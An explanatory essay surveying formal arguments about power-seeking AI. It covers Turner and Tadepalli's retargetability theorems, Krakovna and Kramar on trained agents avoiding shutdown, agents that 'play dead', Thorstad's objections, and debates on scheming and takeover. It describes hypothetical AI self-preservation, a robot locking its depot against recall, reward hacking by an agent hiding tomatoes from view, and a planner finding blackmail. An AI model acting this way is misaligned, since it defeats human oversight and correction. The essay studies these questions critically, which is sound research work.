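An agent's choices are easier to predict when it has a chance at *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No situation can be better for an expected utility maximizer, and coming close is nearly as good. If its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0, being able to secure any outcome with a probability of 99% is worth at least 0.99, so the agent would prefer this to anything worth less, setting aside what it would take to get there. Tarsney notes that the agent might still decline if its prospects were already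 very good or if gaining the power required large sacrifices. The theorems may predict relatively little in a world where no one can get close to absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet private life.

An agent can have absolute power in this sense without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, where each friend has absolute power over the pizza because the others are so deferential that they would accept any toppings that friend suggested.

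### What each model assumes

| | What the agent values | How it chooses | The environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Rewards on states, added up or averaged over time | Follows an optimal policy | Finite and fully observed, with branches that match in structure |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | The final state of each region, added together | Picks the best available strategy | Separate regions linked only by resources, which never do harm |
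| Gallow | Whole worlds, with independent random values | Maximizes expected utility | Any specified decision, though the bias toward more choices depends on its details |
| Tarsney | Final outcomes, with random values that favor none in advance | Maximizes expected utility | Any finite tree of choices and chance events with at least three outcomes |

All four models assume that the agent finds and takes its best option, so none of them covers a robot that accepts arriving 99% of the time. In 2023, Turner added a note to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a post about the results for optimal policies, calling the post "practically irrelevant to alignment", partly because real policies aren't optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the approach to many agents that don't choose optimally, relying on their retargetability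 instead of optimality.

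## Do the theorems still hold for agents that do not choose optimally?

The counting argument behind Turner and colleagues' theorems requires only that an agent's choice change when someone swaps the rewards for two outcomes, not that the agent always find its best option. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and the computer scientist Prasad Tadepalli therefore replace the assumption of optimality with this property, called retargetability. Their theorems cover satisficers, agents that choose with a lot of noise, and even agents that always pick the worst option.

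### A satisficer and three fruits

Suppose a robot can take a cherry, an apple or a banana. The fruits are worth 3, 2 and 1 to it, in some order. The robot accepts any fruit worth at least 2 and picks among those at random.

| Cherry | Apple | Banana | Fruits that pass | Chance of taking the apple or banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Cherry, apple | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Cherry, banana | 1/2 |
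| 2 | 3 | 1 | Cherry, apple | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Cherry, banana | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Apple, banana | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Apple, banana | 1 |

Averaged over the six relabelings, the robot takes the apple or banana with probability (4 × 1/2 + 2 × 1) ÷ 6 = 2/3. A maximizer has the same average. The satisficer's tendency is weaker in that it is as likely to take the cherry as not in four of the six rows.

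If being off replaces the cherry and two rooms replace the other fruits, the table describes a robot that stays on two-thirds of the time. The effect grows with the number of outcomes. Suppose there are 100 final states, one of which is being off, and 50 of the 100 are good enough. Being off is good enough under half of the relabelings, and even then the robot has at most a 2% chance of choosing it, because it is one of 50 acceptable states. A maximizer is certain to choose shutdown under one relabeling in a hundred.

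### Why the count survives

Turner and Tadepalli show that this pattern holds for any rule that meets two conditions:

- Swapping labels in the goal swaps the choice. If the robot takes the cherry half the time, and someone exchanges the values of the cherry and the apple, it now takes the apple half the time.
- Adding options to a set never lowers the chance that the choice comes from that set. The robot can't be less likely to take "an apple or a banana" than to take an apple.

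Probabilities always satisfy the condition about adding options, so the argument depends mainly on the condition about labels. Suppose that, for some assignment of values, the robot is more likely to take the cherry than the other two fruits combined. If the values of the cherry and the apple are swapped, the apple gets the cherry's old chance of being chosen, so "apple or banana" is at least that likely. The cherry gets the apple's old chance, which was smaller, so the robot now favors the other fruits. Swapping the values of the cherry and the banana also reverses the tendency, but it gives a different assignment, because the apple is the most likely choice after the first swap and the banana after the second. So for every assignment that favors the cherry, at least two favor the other fruits.

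In general, if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many relabelings favor the larger set as favor the smaller. The agent is then at least as likely to choose from the larger set as from the smaller under at least n/(n + 1) of all relabelings, or 99.8% when n is 500. This requires that the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged.

The theorems can also apply when the swapped quantities aren't values. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death in a video game only if the number is 1. The rule chooses survival for the other five numbers, without comparing any outcomes. Thorstad expects his objection to counting relabelings to apply to these later theorems too.

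### Rules the theorems cover

Besides maximizers, minimizers and satisficers, the results cover *Boltzmann-rational* agents, which choose noisily but favor better options. They pick an option with probability proportional to exp(value / T), where the "temperature" T sets the amount of noise. The results also cover agents that draw a few options at random and keep the best, and *quantilizers*, which researchers have proposed as a safer alternative to maximizers. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of options, as weighted by a base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli's result is for a uniform base distribution, which gives every option equal weight.

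For the three fruits, these rules give the following chances of taking the cherry:

| Rule | Cherry worth 3 | Cherry worth 2 | Cherry worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimizer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy chooser (temperature 1) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Better of two random draws | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Satisficer (threshold 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Quantilizer (top half) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

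Each row adds up to 1 because each value belongs to one fruit and the robot always takes exactly one fruit. The cherry has each value in two of the six relabelings, so its average chance of being taken is 1/3 under every rule. The average chance for the apple or banana is 2/3 because they are two of the three fruits, regardless of how hard the robot tries to get a good one.

Turner and Tadepalli prove a version of the theorems for every rule that chooses based only on the options' expected utilities, including odd ones such as picking the option whose expected utility is closest to 1. Making an agent less ambitious does not remove the tendency if the agent still chooses by expected utility alone.

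### Rules they leave out

Some rules have a built-in bias toward particular options. Turner and Tadepalli describe a "stubborn" rule that makes the same choice whatever its settings, so it cannot be retargeted.

A satisficer can have such a bias too. Suppose the robot always inspects the cherry first and takes the first fruit worth at least 2. It then takes the cherry in four of the six relabelings, compared with an average of two if it picked at random among the acceptable fruits. Many everyday satisficers search in some order, like a driver who takes the first parking space within five minutes' walk. The theorem about satisficers depends on the random pick among acceptable options. A robot that first checks whether being off is good enough could shut down far more often than one that picks at random.

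These results also don't cover systems trained to imitate people. Such a system takes the cherry if the people it copies take it, and changing the fruits' values affects its choice only if it changes theirs. It may still gather resources, but only because the people it copies do.

Finally, a learner may never discover the outcomes that require power. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple room by room. They consider which screen the player will be looking at after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so a perfect planner would leave the room for most ways of rewarding the final screen. But DQN, a well-known learning program from 2015, never learned to leave the first room. Rewards elsewhere couldn't affect what it learned, so changing them couldn't redirect it there.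 Go-Explore, a later program that explores much better, probably can be redirected this way.

In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli gave a similar reason why the reinforcement learning agents of the time were not dangerous. They argued that resisting shutdown would have been optimal for most rewards, but that the agents couldn't learn such complex sequences of actions.

### Random moves and random destinations

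An agent that chooses each action at random doesn't seek power, even if choosing an outcome at random counts as power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to randomly turning a car's steering wheel and the second to driving to a randomly chosen destination.

In Pac-Man, a player who presses random keys soon runs into a ghost. A player who picks a final state at random and then steers there will usually avoid the nearby ghost, because most final states lie further on. Suppose that getting past the ghosts takes 20 correct two-way turns in a row. A player who turns at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. If 999 of 1,000 final states lie beyond those turns, a player who picks a final state at random and steers there gets past the ghosts 99.9% of the time.

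The player with the random destination has to be very good at steering. The theorems' count of the outcomes an agent can bring about assumes this skill.

The predictions can reverse if we relabel actions instead of outcomes. *Montezuma's Revenge* has five basic actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that the player will die unless it starts by going down. If each action has its own reward and the agent takes the action with the highest reward, it goes down for only one-fifth of the relabelings, so it usually dies. If the rewards are for later outcomes, an agent that plans for them usually goes down and lives. Both results follow from the same kind of counting, which we can apply only if we know what the agent's choices depend on.

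### From decision rules to trained agents

These theorems can apply when the training process is retargetable, even if the finished agent is not. For example, engineers may be unable to change a trained robot's goal, but they might have produced a robot with a different goal by training with a different reward.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) apply the retargetability theorem to the goals that training leaves open, meaning every goal for which the agent's behavior in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's experience fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end." When other researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

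Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. They swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state that the agent can visit repeatedly. The resulting goal still fits the training, because the agent never encountered either state there. But if shutdown was optimal before the swap, it no longer is. With n suitable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favor avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% when n is 9.

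Their model gives shutdown a further disadvantage. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward for another state on every visit. A very patient agent would prefer a garage worth 1 per visit to a shutdown worth 5, since it would be ahead after six visits. Rewards are never negative in the model, so continuing to run can't reduce the total the agent has collected.

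The result also assumes that training picks one of the compatible goals at random, that the agent values the future highly, and that it can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Krakovna and Kramar call these simplifying assumptions and invite work that relaxes them. Their proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally for whichever goal it has learned, although the general theorem they apply doesn't require optimality.

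### Reliable is not the same as easy to redirect

Robustness and retargetability come apart in the examples from *The ground of optimization*:

| System | Robust? | Retargetable? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, to pushes and new starting points | No |
| Tree | Yes, highly | Barely, since a new target means editing the genes in all its cells |
| Robot moving a ball | Yes, to many changes in its surroundings | Yes, by changing a few memory cells |
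| Billiard table | No | No |

Nudging a billiard ball changes where the balls come to rest, but the table doesn't gain a new target that it would reach despite further nudges.

The two properties may even conflict. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) defines both for patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. One can build a working computer in this grid and retarget it by changing its input. But then anything in its surroundings that changes the input stops it from producing the original result. Similarly, a child who turns the dial on a thermostat can stop the house from reaching the temperature originally set.

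The theorems depend on how easily a system's target can be swapped, not on how reliably the system reaches it. Suppose a delivery robot follows a memorized list of turns to any of ten addresses. Typing in a different address sends it somewhere else, so we can count over the addresses and find that it leaves the depot for most of them. The count would be the same even if one closed road would stop the robot from arriving. A ball reliably rolls to the bottom of its valley, but it has no internal goal to change, so the theorems don't apply to it.

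Robustness and retargetability are still connected in practice. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach many different tasks. A robot that can get around obstacles on the way to one address may need only a new address to do the same on the way to another. If engineers keep building general-purpose machines, many may be both robust and retargetable. This would result from what people find useful, since a machine built for one task could be just as reliable without being easy to redirect.

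It also matters which targets are easy to swap. A thermostat with 20 settings has 19 that aim for a temperature other than 68°F, but anyone can switch it off at any setting. Its retargetability therefore gives no reason to expect it to resist shutdown.

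## Do facts about most possible goals tell us what one system will do?

The theorems about power-seeking are about how many possible goals would make staying on the best choice for an agent in a fixed environment. The inference from robustness is instead about a system with one fixed target, and how many situations there are in which fuel, options or continued operation would help it reach that target.

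### Rows and columns

A table could have a row for each of ten goals and a column for each of ten conditions, with a tick wherever spare fuel would raise the chance of success. If 90 of the 100 boxes have ticks, Bostrom's thesis, which is about a wide range of goals and a wide range of situations, is true of this table. If each goal has one empty box, in a different column from the others, fuel helps every steerer in nine of the ten conditions. If all ten empty boxes are in the bottom row, fuel never helps a steerer with that goal. Every column has nine ticks and one empty box in both arrangements, so we can't distinguish them by counting goals in one environment.

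Counting goals is useful to someone who knows the environment but not the agent's goal. Someone who knows the target but not the circumstances can count conditions instead, like the engineer whose robot needed spare fuel on seven routes out of ten. Either count has to be weighted by how likely each case is. The engineer can log how often the robot gets each route, but nobody has a similar record of how often each possible goal turns up in a machine. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their "most" gives every relabeling equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice.

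Some of the mathematics does vary the environment. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one setting will behave the same way in a similar one. One result covers agents that choose almost optimally for a reward function researchers can compute. Suppose every policy within some margin ε of the optimum shuts down in fewer than 20 steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the optimum shuts down in fewer than 21, unless it "plays dead". An agent plays dead by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the environment, yet an agent in the changed environment may never shut down.

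Another result covers systems such as language models, whose output can change only by a limited amount when the input changes slightly. It puts an upper bound on how fast the probability of not shutting down can rise as conditions move away from the tested ones, and it doesn't require a reward function. Both results concern a particular agent, or agents with a particular reward, but they offer little reassurance about conditions very unlike the test.

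### Staying on is not taking over

Thorstad makes three objections to treating Turner and colleagues' theorems as evidence that AI systems will disempower humanity. One is that the theorems support the wrong premise. The argument for danger has to show that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity. A theorem about avoiding shutdown is relevant only to a later step, answering the objection that people could switch such an agent off. Turner and colleagues merely conjecture that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

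Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap. The first is that agents might take resources to keep their options open and to stop people from closing them. But an agent can value open options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the theorems already show agents seeking power. But in the theorems, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that in order to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

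This objection weakens the inference about steerers less, because that conclusion covers avoiding shutdown and keeping options open as well as gathering resources. But the claim about resources needs separate support.

### Dreamland

Thorstad also doubts that the threat would last, because a small change to the environment seems to remove it. He takes one of Turner and colleagues' examples, in which an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms, and replaces the single shutdown state with a large network called Dreamland. Each state in Dreamland stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep, and the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is big enough to contain a copy of what each room offers, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most relabelings.

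For example, the delivery robot could switch off or end up in the garage or the weather station, and staying on was best for two-thirds of the relabelings. If we replace "off" with 98 states in which the robot sits in a locked cupboard, thinking of a different number in each, the best of the 100 final states is in the cupboard for 98% of the relabelings.

Accepting this result means accepting that we could easily make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Those who reject it will probably say that a sophisticated agent would recognize the trick and not care about the difference between 41 sheep and 42. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer but thinks it abandons the counting argument. If the robot values all 98 states alike, they count as one outcome, and staying on is again best for two-thirds of the relabelings. The percentage therefore depends on which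 differences matter to the agent, but the counting argument was supposed to work without that information.

A defender can reply that people build machines to do things in the outside world, so differences in that world, rather than numbers of sheep, will matter to the machines. This is reasonable and restores much of the case that machines will avoid shutdown. But it assumes something about what agents want, and it leaves open how many of those differences matter to a given machine.

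### An agent has only its own values

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its own values and not on relabelings of them. In his example, an agent values eight states as follows:

| Shut down | Starting point | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1 |

This agent shuts itself down. If shutdown swaps values with one of the states worth 1 in the right room, the agent goes right, and if it swaps with one of the states worth 2 in the left room, the agent goes left. Shutdown is worth 3 in only one-eighth of the relabelings, but the agent with the original values still shuts down every time. Similarly, almost no seven-digit number reaches the local fire station, but a caller who has looked up the number gets through.

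The relabelings would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who enjoys robbing old ladies, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of labelings that favor a crime from one of two to 18 of 24, but it barely raises the chance that he commits one.

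Thorstad then argues that a superintelligent agent with imperfect training could still reliably learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. The comparison is weaker here because a machine might understand what people value and not value it itself. Tarsney includes this possibility, known as the *orthogonality thesis*, among the premises that connect power-seeking with catastrophe. The thesis is roughly that intelligence doesn't give an agent any particular final goals. Whether a machine could easily have had different values therefore depends on how its training shapes them.

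### Wages, bank robbery and world domination

An agent that pursues power may pursue only a little. Thorstad separates three claims, each needing more support than the one before.

| Claim | What it says | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness ("Goal Realization") | Certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations | Facts about which means serve which ends |
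| Pursuit ("Goal Pursuit") | A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to go after those things | Also, how agents choose and how they weigh one goal against another |
| Extreme pursuit ("Catastrophic Goal Pursuit") | They would do so to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity | Also, how much power they want and how little they mind the harm |

Thorstad says he very much hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people would rob a bank than hope to be paid, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. He thinks this is partly because they would fail, but also because most people find the prospect unappealing.

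A companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), looks more closely at the step from saying that something is useful to an agent to saying that the agent will pursue it. Staying in operation can serve one of an agent's goals while getting in the way of another, such as respecting what people want. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know all its goals and how it settles conflicts between them. The final step, to existential catastrophe, is harder still to justify, because a catastrophe would itself ruin many goals. A delivery robot, for instance, needs people to send parcels.

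Thorstad describes two kinds of agent that would take over even though they place negative value on disempowering humanity. Suppose an agent values each extra unit of some product at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at −1,000,000. If taking over would let it make 10,000 more units, it has no reason to take over. If it valued the disempowerment at only −1,000, it would take over, which Thorstad calls *catastrophic underweighting*. It would also take over if it kept the original −1,000,000 but could make ten million more units, which he calls *rapid swamping*.

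Researchers have found many smaller failures. In one experiment, an agent that earned reward for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another agent learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that such examples often involve very simple systems. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would infect everyone with tumors to find a cure for cancer faster, a scenario from Stuart Russell. It answered no and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because an answer to a hypothetical question doesn't show what a system would do in the middle of a long task. The tomato experiment is also weak evidence about whether machines will try to control the world.

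### Counting as a way to express ignorance

Tarsney's account suggests an answer to the objection about relabelings. The random goals in his model represent the ignorance of an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals. On this view, a count over goals is a starting estimate and doesn't require the claim that the agent might have been different.

How useful the estimate is depends on what else the observer knows. Suppose one of 100 relabelings favors shutdown and the other 99 favor staying on. With no further information, the chance that the agent favors shutdown is 1%. If training makes the shutdown goal ten times as likely as each of the others, the chance rises to 10/109, or about 9%. If training makes it a thousand times as likely, the chance is 1,000/1,099, or about 91%. Turner and colleagues recognize that we have such information, since designers usually try to specify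 a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Krakovna and Kramar take some of this information into account by counting only the goals that fit an agent's training. These goals differ only in the rewards they assign to states the agent never encountered in training. No training result could have distinguished them, so in that sense the agent might have ended up with a different one.

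They swap the reward for shutdown only with the rewards for states that the agent can visit often enough. If it can first reach a garage at step t and stay there, its discounted number of visits is

γᵗ⁻¹ / (1 − γ)

and this must exceed 1. For a garage ten steps away, the figure is about 3.9 when γ is 0.9 but only about 0.004 when γ is 0.5. So the more an agent values the future, the more goals in the count favor avoiding shutdown.

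Thorstad's objection now applies to the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits. Training can be more likely to produce one goal than another even when both fit equally well. An agent that has learned to accept shutdown in a thousand varied situations may well accept it in the next, even though another goal that fits the evidence would lead it to refuse. Gunter and colleagues' result for language models covers part of this when the new situation resembles the tested ones, but Krakovna and Kramar consider a much larger change in the situation.

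Other arguments rely on how training works rather than on counting possible goals. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo and colleagues argue that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. They reason that a system with such goals would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behavior, and that the reward it earned would strengthen those goals. This argument addresses how likely the goals are, but it assumes that the system already has them and understands its situation. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith limits his claim to systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives. He expects such systems to have incentives to seek power by default, but allows that training them not to seek it might be fairly easy if people try.

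### Turner's later reservations

Turner came to doubt that much about trained systems follows from the theorems. In 2022, Turner argued that trained systems do not, in general, try to obtain reward. In many common training methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward each time it puts trash in a can, training strengthens its routines for spotting and grabbing trash. It doesn't follow that the robot will value the reward, or that it would rather press a button that delivers reward than pick up trash. On this view, a theorem about the best policies for most reward functions doesn't establish what most trained systems will want.

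Turner has since become somewhat less confident that trained systems won't seek reward. Language models have already been trained on text about reward before this kind of training begins, so it could strengthen thoughts about reward. Turner still doesn't expect reward to become the models' main aim without deliberate encouragement.

*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) also criticizes counting arguments about what training produces ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Turner mainly criticizes the argument that training will probably produce AI systems that secretly scheme against people, because more schemers than non-schemers would earn high reward. He compares this with a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs of numbers with 19,999 possible sums. Almost every function that fits the examples gives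 wrong answers elsewhere, and one picked at random would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. Real networks still learn to solve new problems, because training strongly favors some of the functions that fit.

The same point counts against picking at random from the goals that fit an agent's training. It doesn't show that trained agents will accept shutdown, since training might favor the wrong goals just as strongly. Turner also thinks the power-seeking theorems are still informative about agents that plan using their own internal ranking of outcomes, and remains worried about people turning AI systems into agents and telling them to complete large projects.

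## Does solving hard problems require a search that finds these strategies?

We can't predict much about one machine by counting possible goals unless we know how training chooses among them. Another argument is based on the difficulty of the task. Some problems may be so hard that most plans that solve them involve gathering resources and getting past obstacles. A system that can find such plans would then find these strategies too, whatever its internal workings or goal.

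### A list of every plan

Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this idea in 2021, in a written conversation about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky said that a strong enough search for plans is dangerous in itself, however the planning is done. He described a malfunctioning time machine with no mind that outputs whatever instructions will in fact lead to more paperclips. If nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, it outputs instructions for building them. Yudkowsky attributes this to how the world works rather than to the machine's character.

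Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, tries to explain the idea through a partly fictional conversation with John Wentworth. Wentworth's character imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He thinks most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, usually in ways that are bad for people. Specifying "get more resources" takes very little information, while specifying everything people value takes a great deal, so few of the plans happen to respect those values. This problem arises before anyone chooses a plan or acts on one, so an AI that only writes down plans on request, often called an *oracle*, would have the same problem as an AI that acts.

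This is another counting argument, about plans instead of goals, and it has a similar weakness. The share of harmful plans on the list matters only if the search is equally likely to pick any plan. A model that has read thousands of research proposals is much more likely to suggest a clinical trial than a bank robbery, even if robberies fill more of the list. The argument applies better to searches that go far beyond anything people have written down, because there are fewer examples to keep the search close to familiar plans.

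Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, asked in the comments why it matters so much if good plans are rare. If one plan in a hundred is good, picking it out takes about 7 bits of information. If one in ten billion is good, it takes about 33 bits, which is not obviously a different kind of problem. Steinhardt suggested training a network to imitate people's judgments of plans and using the network to guide the search. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, replied that there might be no good plans to learn from. At ten hours per plan, judging 100 million of them would take about 100,000 years.

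Steinhardt answered that people can compare two bad plans and say which is closer to a good one. Researchers had used comparisons like this to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. He thought the true requirement was probably between 1,000 and 100,000 bits, but expected the method to keep working as the number grew. His reply weakens the claim that good plans are too rare to find. But comparisons help less if people can't tell which of two plans is better, and a harmful step deep in a long plan to cure cancer is harder to recognize than a bad backflip.

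### From hard targets to resources

Without the imaginary list, the argument runs as follows.

1. Fixed recipes rarely hit hard targets, because too many different things can happen along the way.
2. A system that hits such targets therefore has to change its plan when something surprises it.
3. If the surprises are varied enough, the system has to be able to consider almost any step that might help.
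4. Gathering resources and removing obstacles often help, and a person trying to stop the system can be an obstacle.
5. So a system that solves hard problems will find these strategies and use them.

Soares defended the claim about recipes in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. Suppose a medical project needs 12 experiments in a row, each with ten possible results. A complete plan written in advance would need a branch for each of a trillion sequences of results. A researcher who stops to think after each experiment has to interpret only 12 results. Soares added that a surprising result may require new concepts, which nobody can work out in advance for every branch. He allowed that cancer might be an exception, curable by an enormous amount of fast trial and error.

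Other commenters tested this on chess by asking whether a very clever author could write a book that lets a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. One of them looked for openings in which Carlsen's replies are easy to predict. A promising line was only about 20% predictable after six moves, and a typical game lasts about 30. The commenter who had thought such a book might work gave up on that approach. A beginner would need a replanner, a program that looks at each new position.

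Replanning matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose each step of a task has a 5% chance of going wrong in an unforeseen way. A system following a fixed plan gets through ten steps 60% of the time, but a hundred only 0.6% of the time. A system that can recover from 95% of these surprises gets through ten steps about 98% of the time and a hundred about 78% of the time. So if a system often completes hundred-step tasks under conditions like these, we can be fairly sure that it recovers from surprises.

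The calculation doesn't show which surprises an AI can recover from. A coding agent may be excellent at repairing failed programs but have no response to someone closing its account. In 2024, the AI safety researchers Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett argued that the ability to recover would be broad in an AI that can do tasks on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which involve a huge number of possible approaches and many unfamiliar problems. If an AI has overcome a hundred varied obstacles on the way to an outcome, they reasoned, it can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. They also argued that working out a response to every obstacle in advance would waste computing power, so training should favor systems that work out responses when they need them.

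Gillen and Barnett call such systems approximately *consequentialist*, meaning that they choose actions for the sake of outcomes. They give a rough mathematical version:

I(a; g | s) ≤ ε

Here a stands for the AI's early actions, s for how things later turn out, g for the AI's goal and ε for a small number. I is mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one thing from knowing another. Once we know how things turned out, we learn almost nothing more from the actions about whether the AI achieved its goal. A rule such as "never say anything false" is different, because we have to look at the actions to see whether the AI followed it.

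They expect real systems to have both kinds of aim, and they deny that a capable AI must pursue its goal by any means. But they worry that simple rules have loopholes. An AI that can't say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell, and a powerful search for ways to succeed will tend to find such loopholes.

The last step of the argument still needs more support than the others. A delivery robot that can handle any surprise has to be able to consider locking the depot so that nobody can recall the robot. It will lock the depot only if the way it chooses plans gives more weight to a higher chance of arriving than to the step's drawbacks. The argument can therefore reach line 4 without assuming that the system maximizes anything, but line 5 needs something close to that assumption, at least for steps that are extreme or have serious drawbacks.

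It also assumes that the target stays the same. In the same comment thread, nostalgebraist observed that people cleaning a kitchen for five minutes behave much like single-minded kitchen cleaners. People who spend months looking for a new job, however, often change their minds about what job they want. If long tasks tend to change the goals of whoever does them, success at a long task is weaker evidence of a fixed target than success at a short one. But a reliable steerer's target can drift only so much, since someone who keeps changing careers may never finish the training for any of them.

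### Why would danger begin at one level of difficulty?

Ngo pointed out that Raemon's argument keeps the same structure if "cure cancer" is replaced with another task, such as beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without seizing resources. Ngo was willing to suppose that it holds for taking over the galaxy. But a defender of the argument would then have to explain where between these tasks it begins to hold, and Ngo saw no reason why it should hold for curing cancer.

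One commenter proposed that what matters is how tricky the task is and how entangled it is with the real world. A company that sells a real product in a crowded industry has to outwit its competitors, and it isn't a very big step from there to outwitting people in general. Ngo said this made sense except for the choice of threshold, and asked why it shouldn't be tasks half as tricky, or ten times as tricky.

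In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky said the question has no very simple answer, but that part of the answer is generality, the ability to learn new subjects. Engineers would find it very hard, he said, to build a system that drives red cars well but couldn't easily learn to drive blue ones, because the tasks have so much in common. Natural selection favored early humans who were good at things like chipping stone axes and outmaneuvering one another, and the same kind of brain later built nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky expected that an AI trained to do sufficiently difficult science would acquire other abilities in the same way, including some that nobody wanted.

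Ngo thought evolution was a misleading guide to AI. Evolution shaped humans to survive and compete, with very little pressure to do science, whereas engineers can train a system mostly on mathematics or research. Such a system might be much better than people at science but worse at gaining power. Ngo therefore focused on how much agency the *first* AI able to do a given task would have. He agreed that a highly intelligent agent with far-reaching goals would probably do something undesirable when given almost any task, but he thought we could infer little from this about the first system to succeed at one of them.

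Neither of them could say exactly where the line falls. There may still be a line, just as there are heaps even though we can't say how many grains make one. But unless we know where it falls, we can't use the argument to predict whether a particular steerer is dangerous based on how difficult its task is.

### A strong search on a small board

Chess programs show that a search can be very strong while considering only a narrow range of actions. Within the game, a chess program does roughly what instrumental convergence would lead us to expect. It captures pieces, keeps its own pieces mobile and protects its king, because these help in most positions. It does nothing to secure its electricity supply, because its search covers only legal moves and no legal move affects the electricity.

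Garrett Baker, another commenter on Raemon's post, suggested that a powerful planner could be safe if people can either state its goal completely within the part of the world it models or check that the actions it recommends won't do terrible harm. Both are possible for chess moves, and the steps of a mathematical proof are also easy to check.

A planner that knows about the wider world can find ways to win at chess that don't depend on its own skill at the game. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that most of us, if told to win, would buy Stockfish, a leading chess program, rather than study the game. Another commenter imagined an oracle that tells its user to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes that his opponent knows about his affair and makes sure to lose. Both strategies aim at checkmate, but a planner can find the blackmail only if it models the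 grandmaster's private life.

Ngo accepted that a chess program would win more reliably if it planned over the whole world, but denied that it needed to do so to win very well. So we can't tell from a long record of victories whether a program searches over only chess moves or the whole world, though we may be able to tell from how its engineers built it.

### Finding, proposing and carrying out

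The argument tends to conflate three stages at which a strategy can enter a system. Suppose the delivery robot's planner finds that a truck parked nearby contains fuel.

| Stage | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The planner works out that taking the truck's fuel would raise the robot's chance of arriving | A search wide enough to include the truck |
| Proposing | The planner includes "take the fuel" in the plan it gives out | A way of ranking plans that doesn't reject this one |
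| Carrying out | The robot, or a person following the plan, takes the fuel | Something that acts on the plan |

People often find strategies they would never carry out. A crime novelist may spend a year working out how to rob a bank. An AI that checks plans for safety would have to find harmful strategies to warn people about them.

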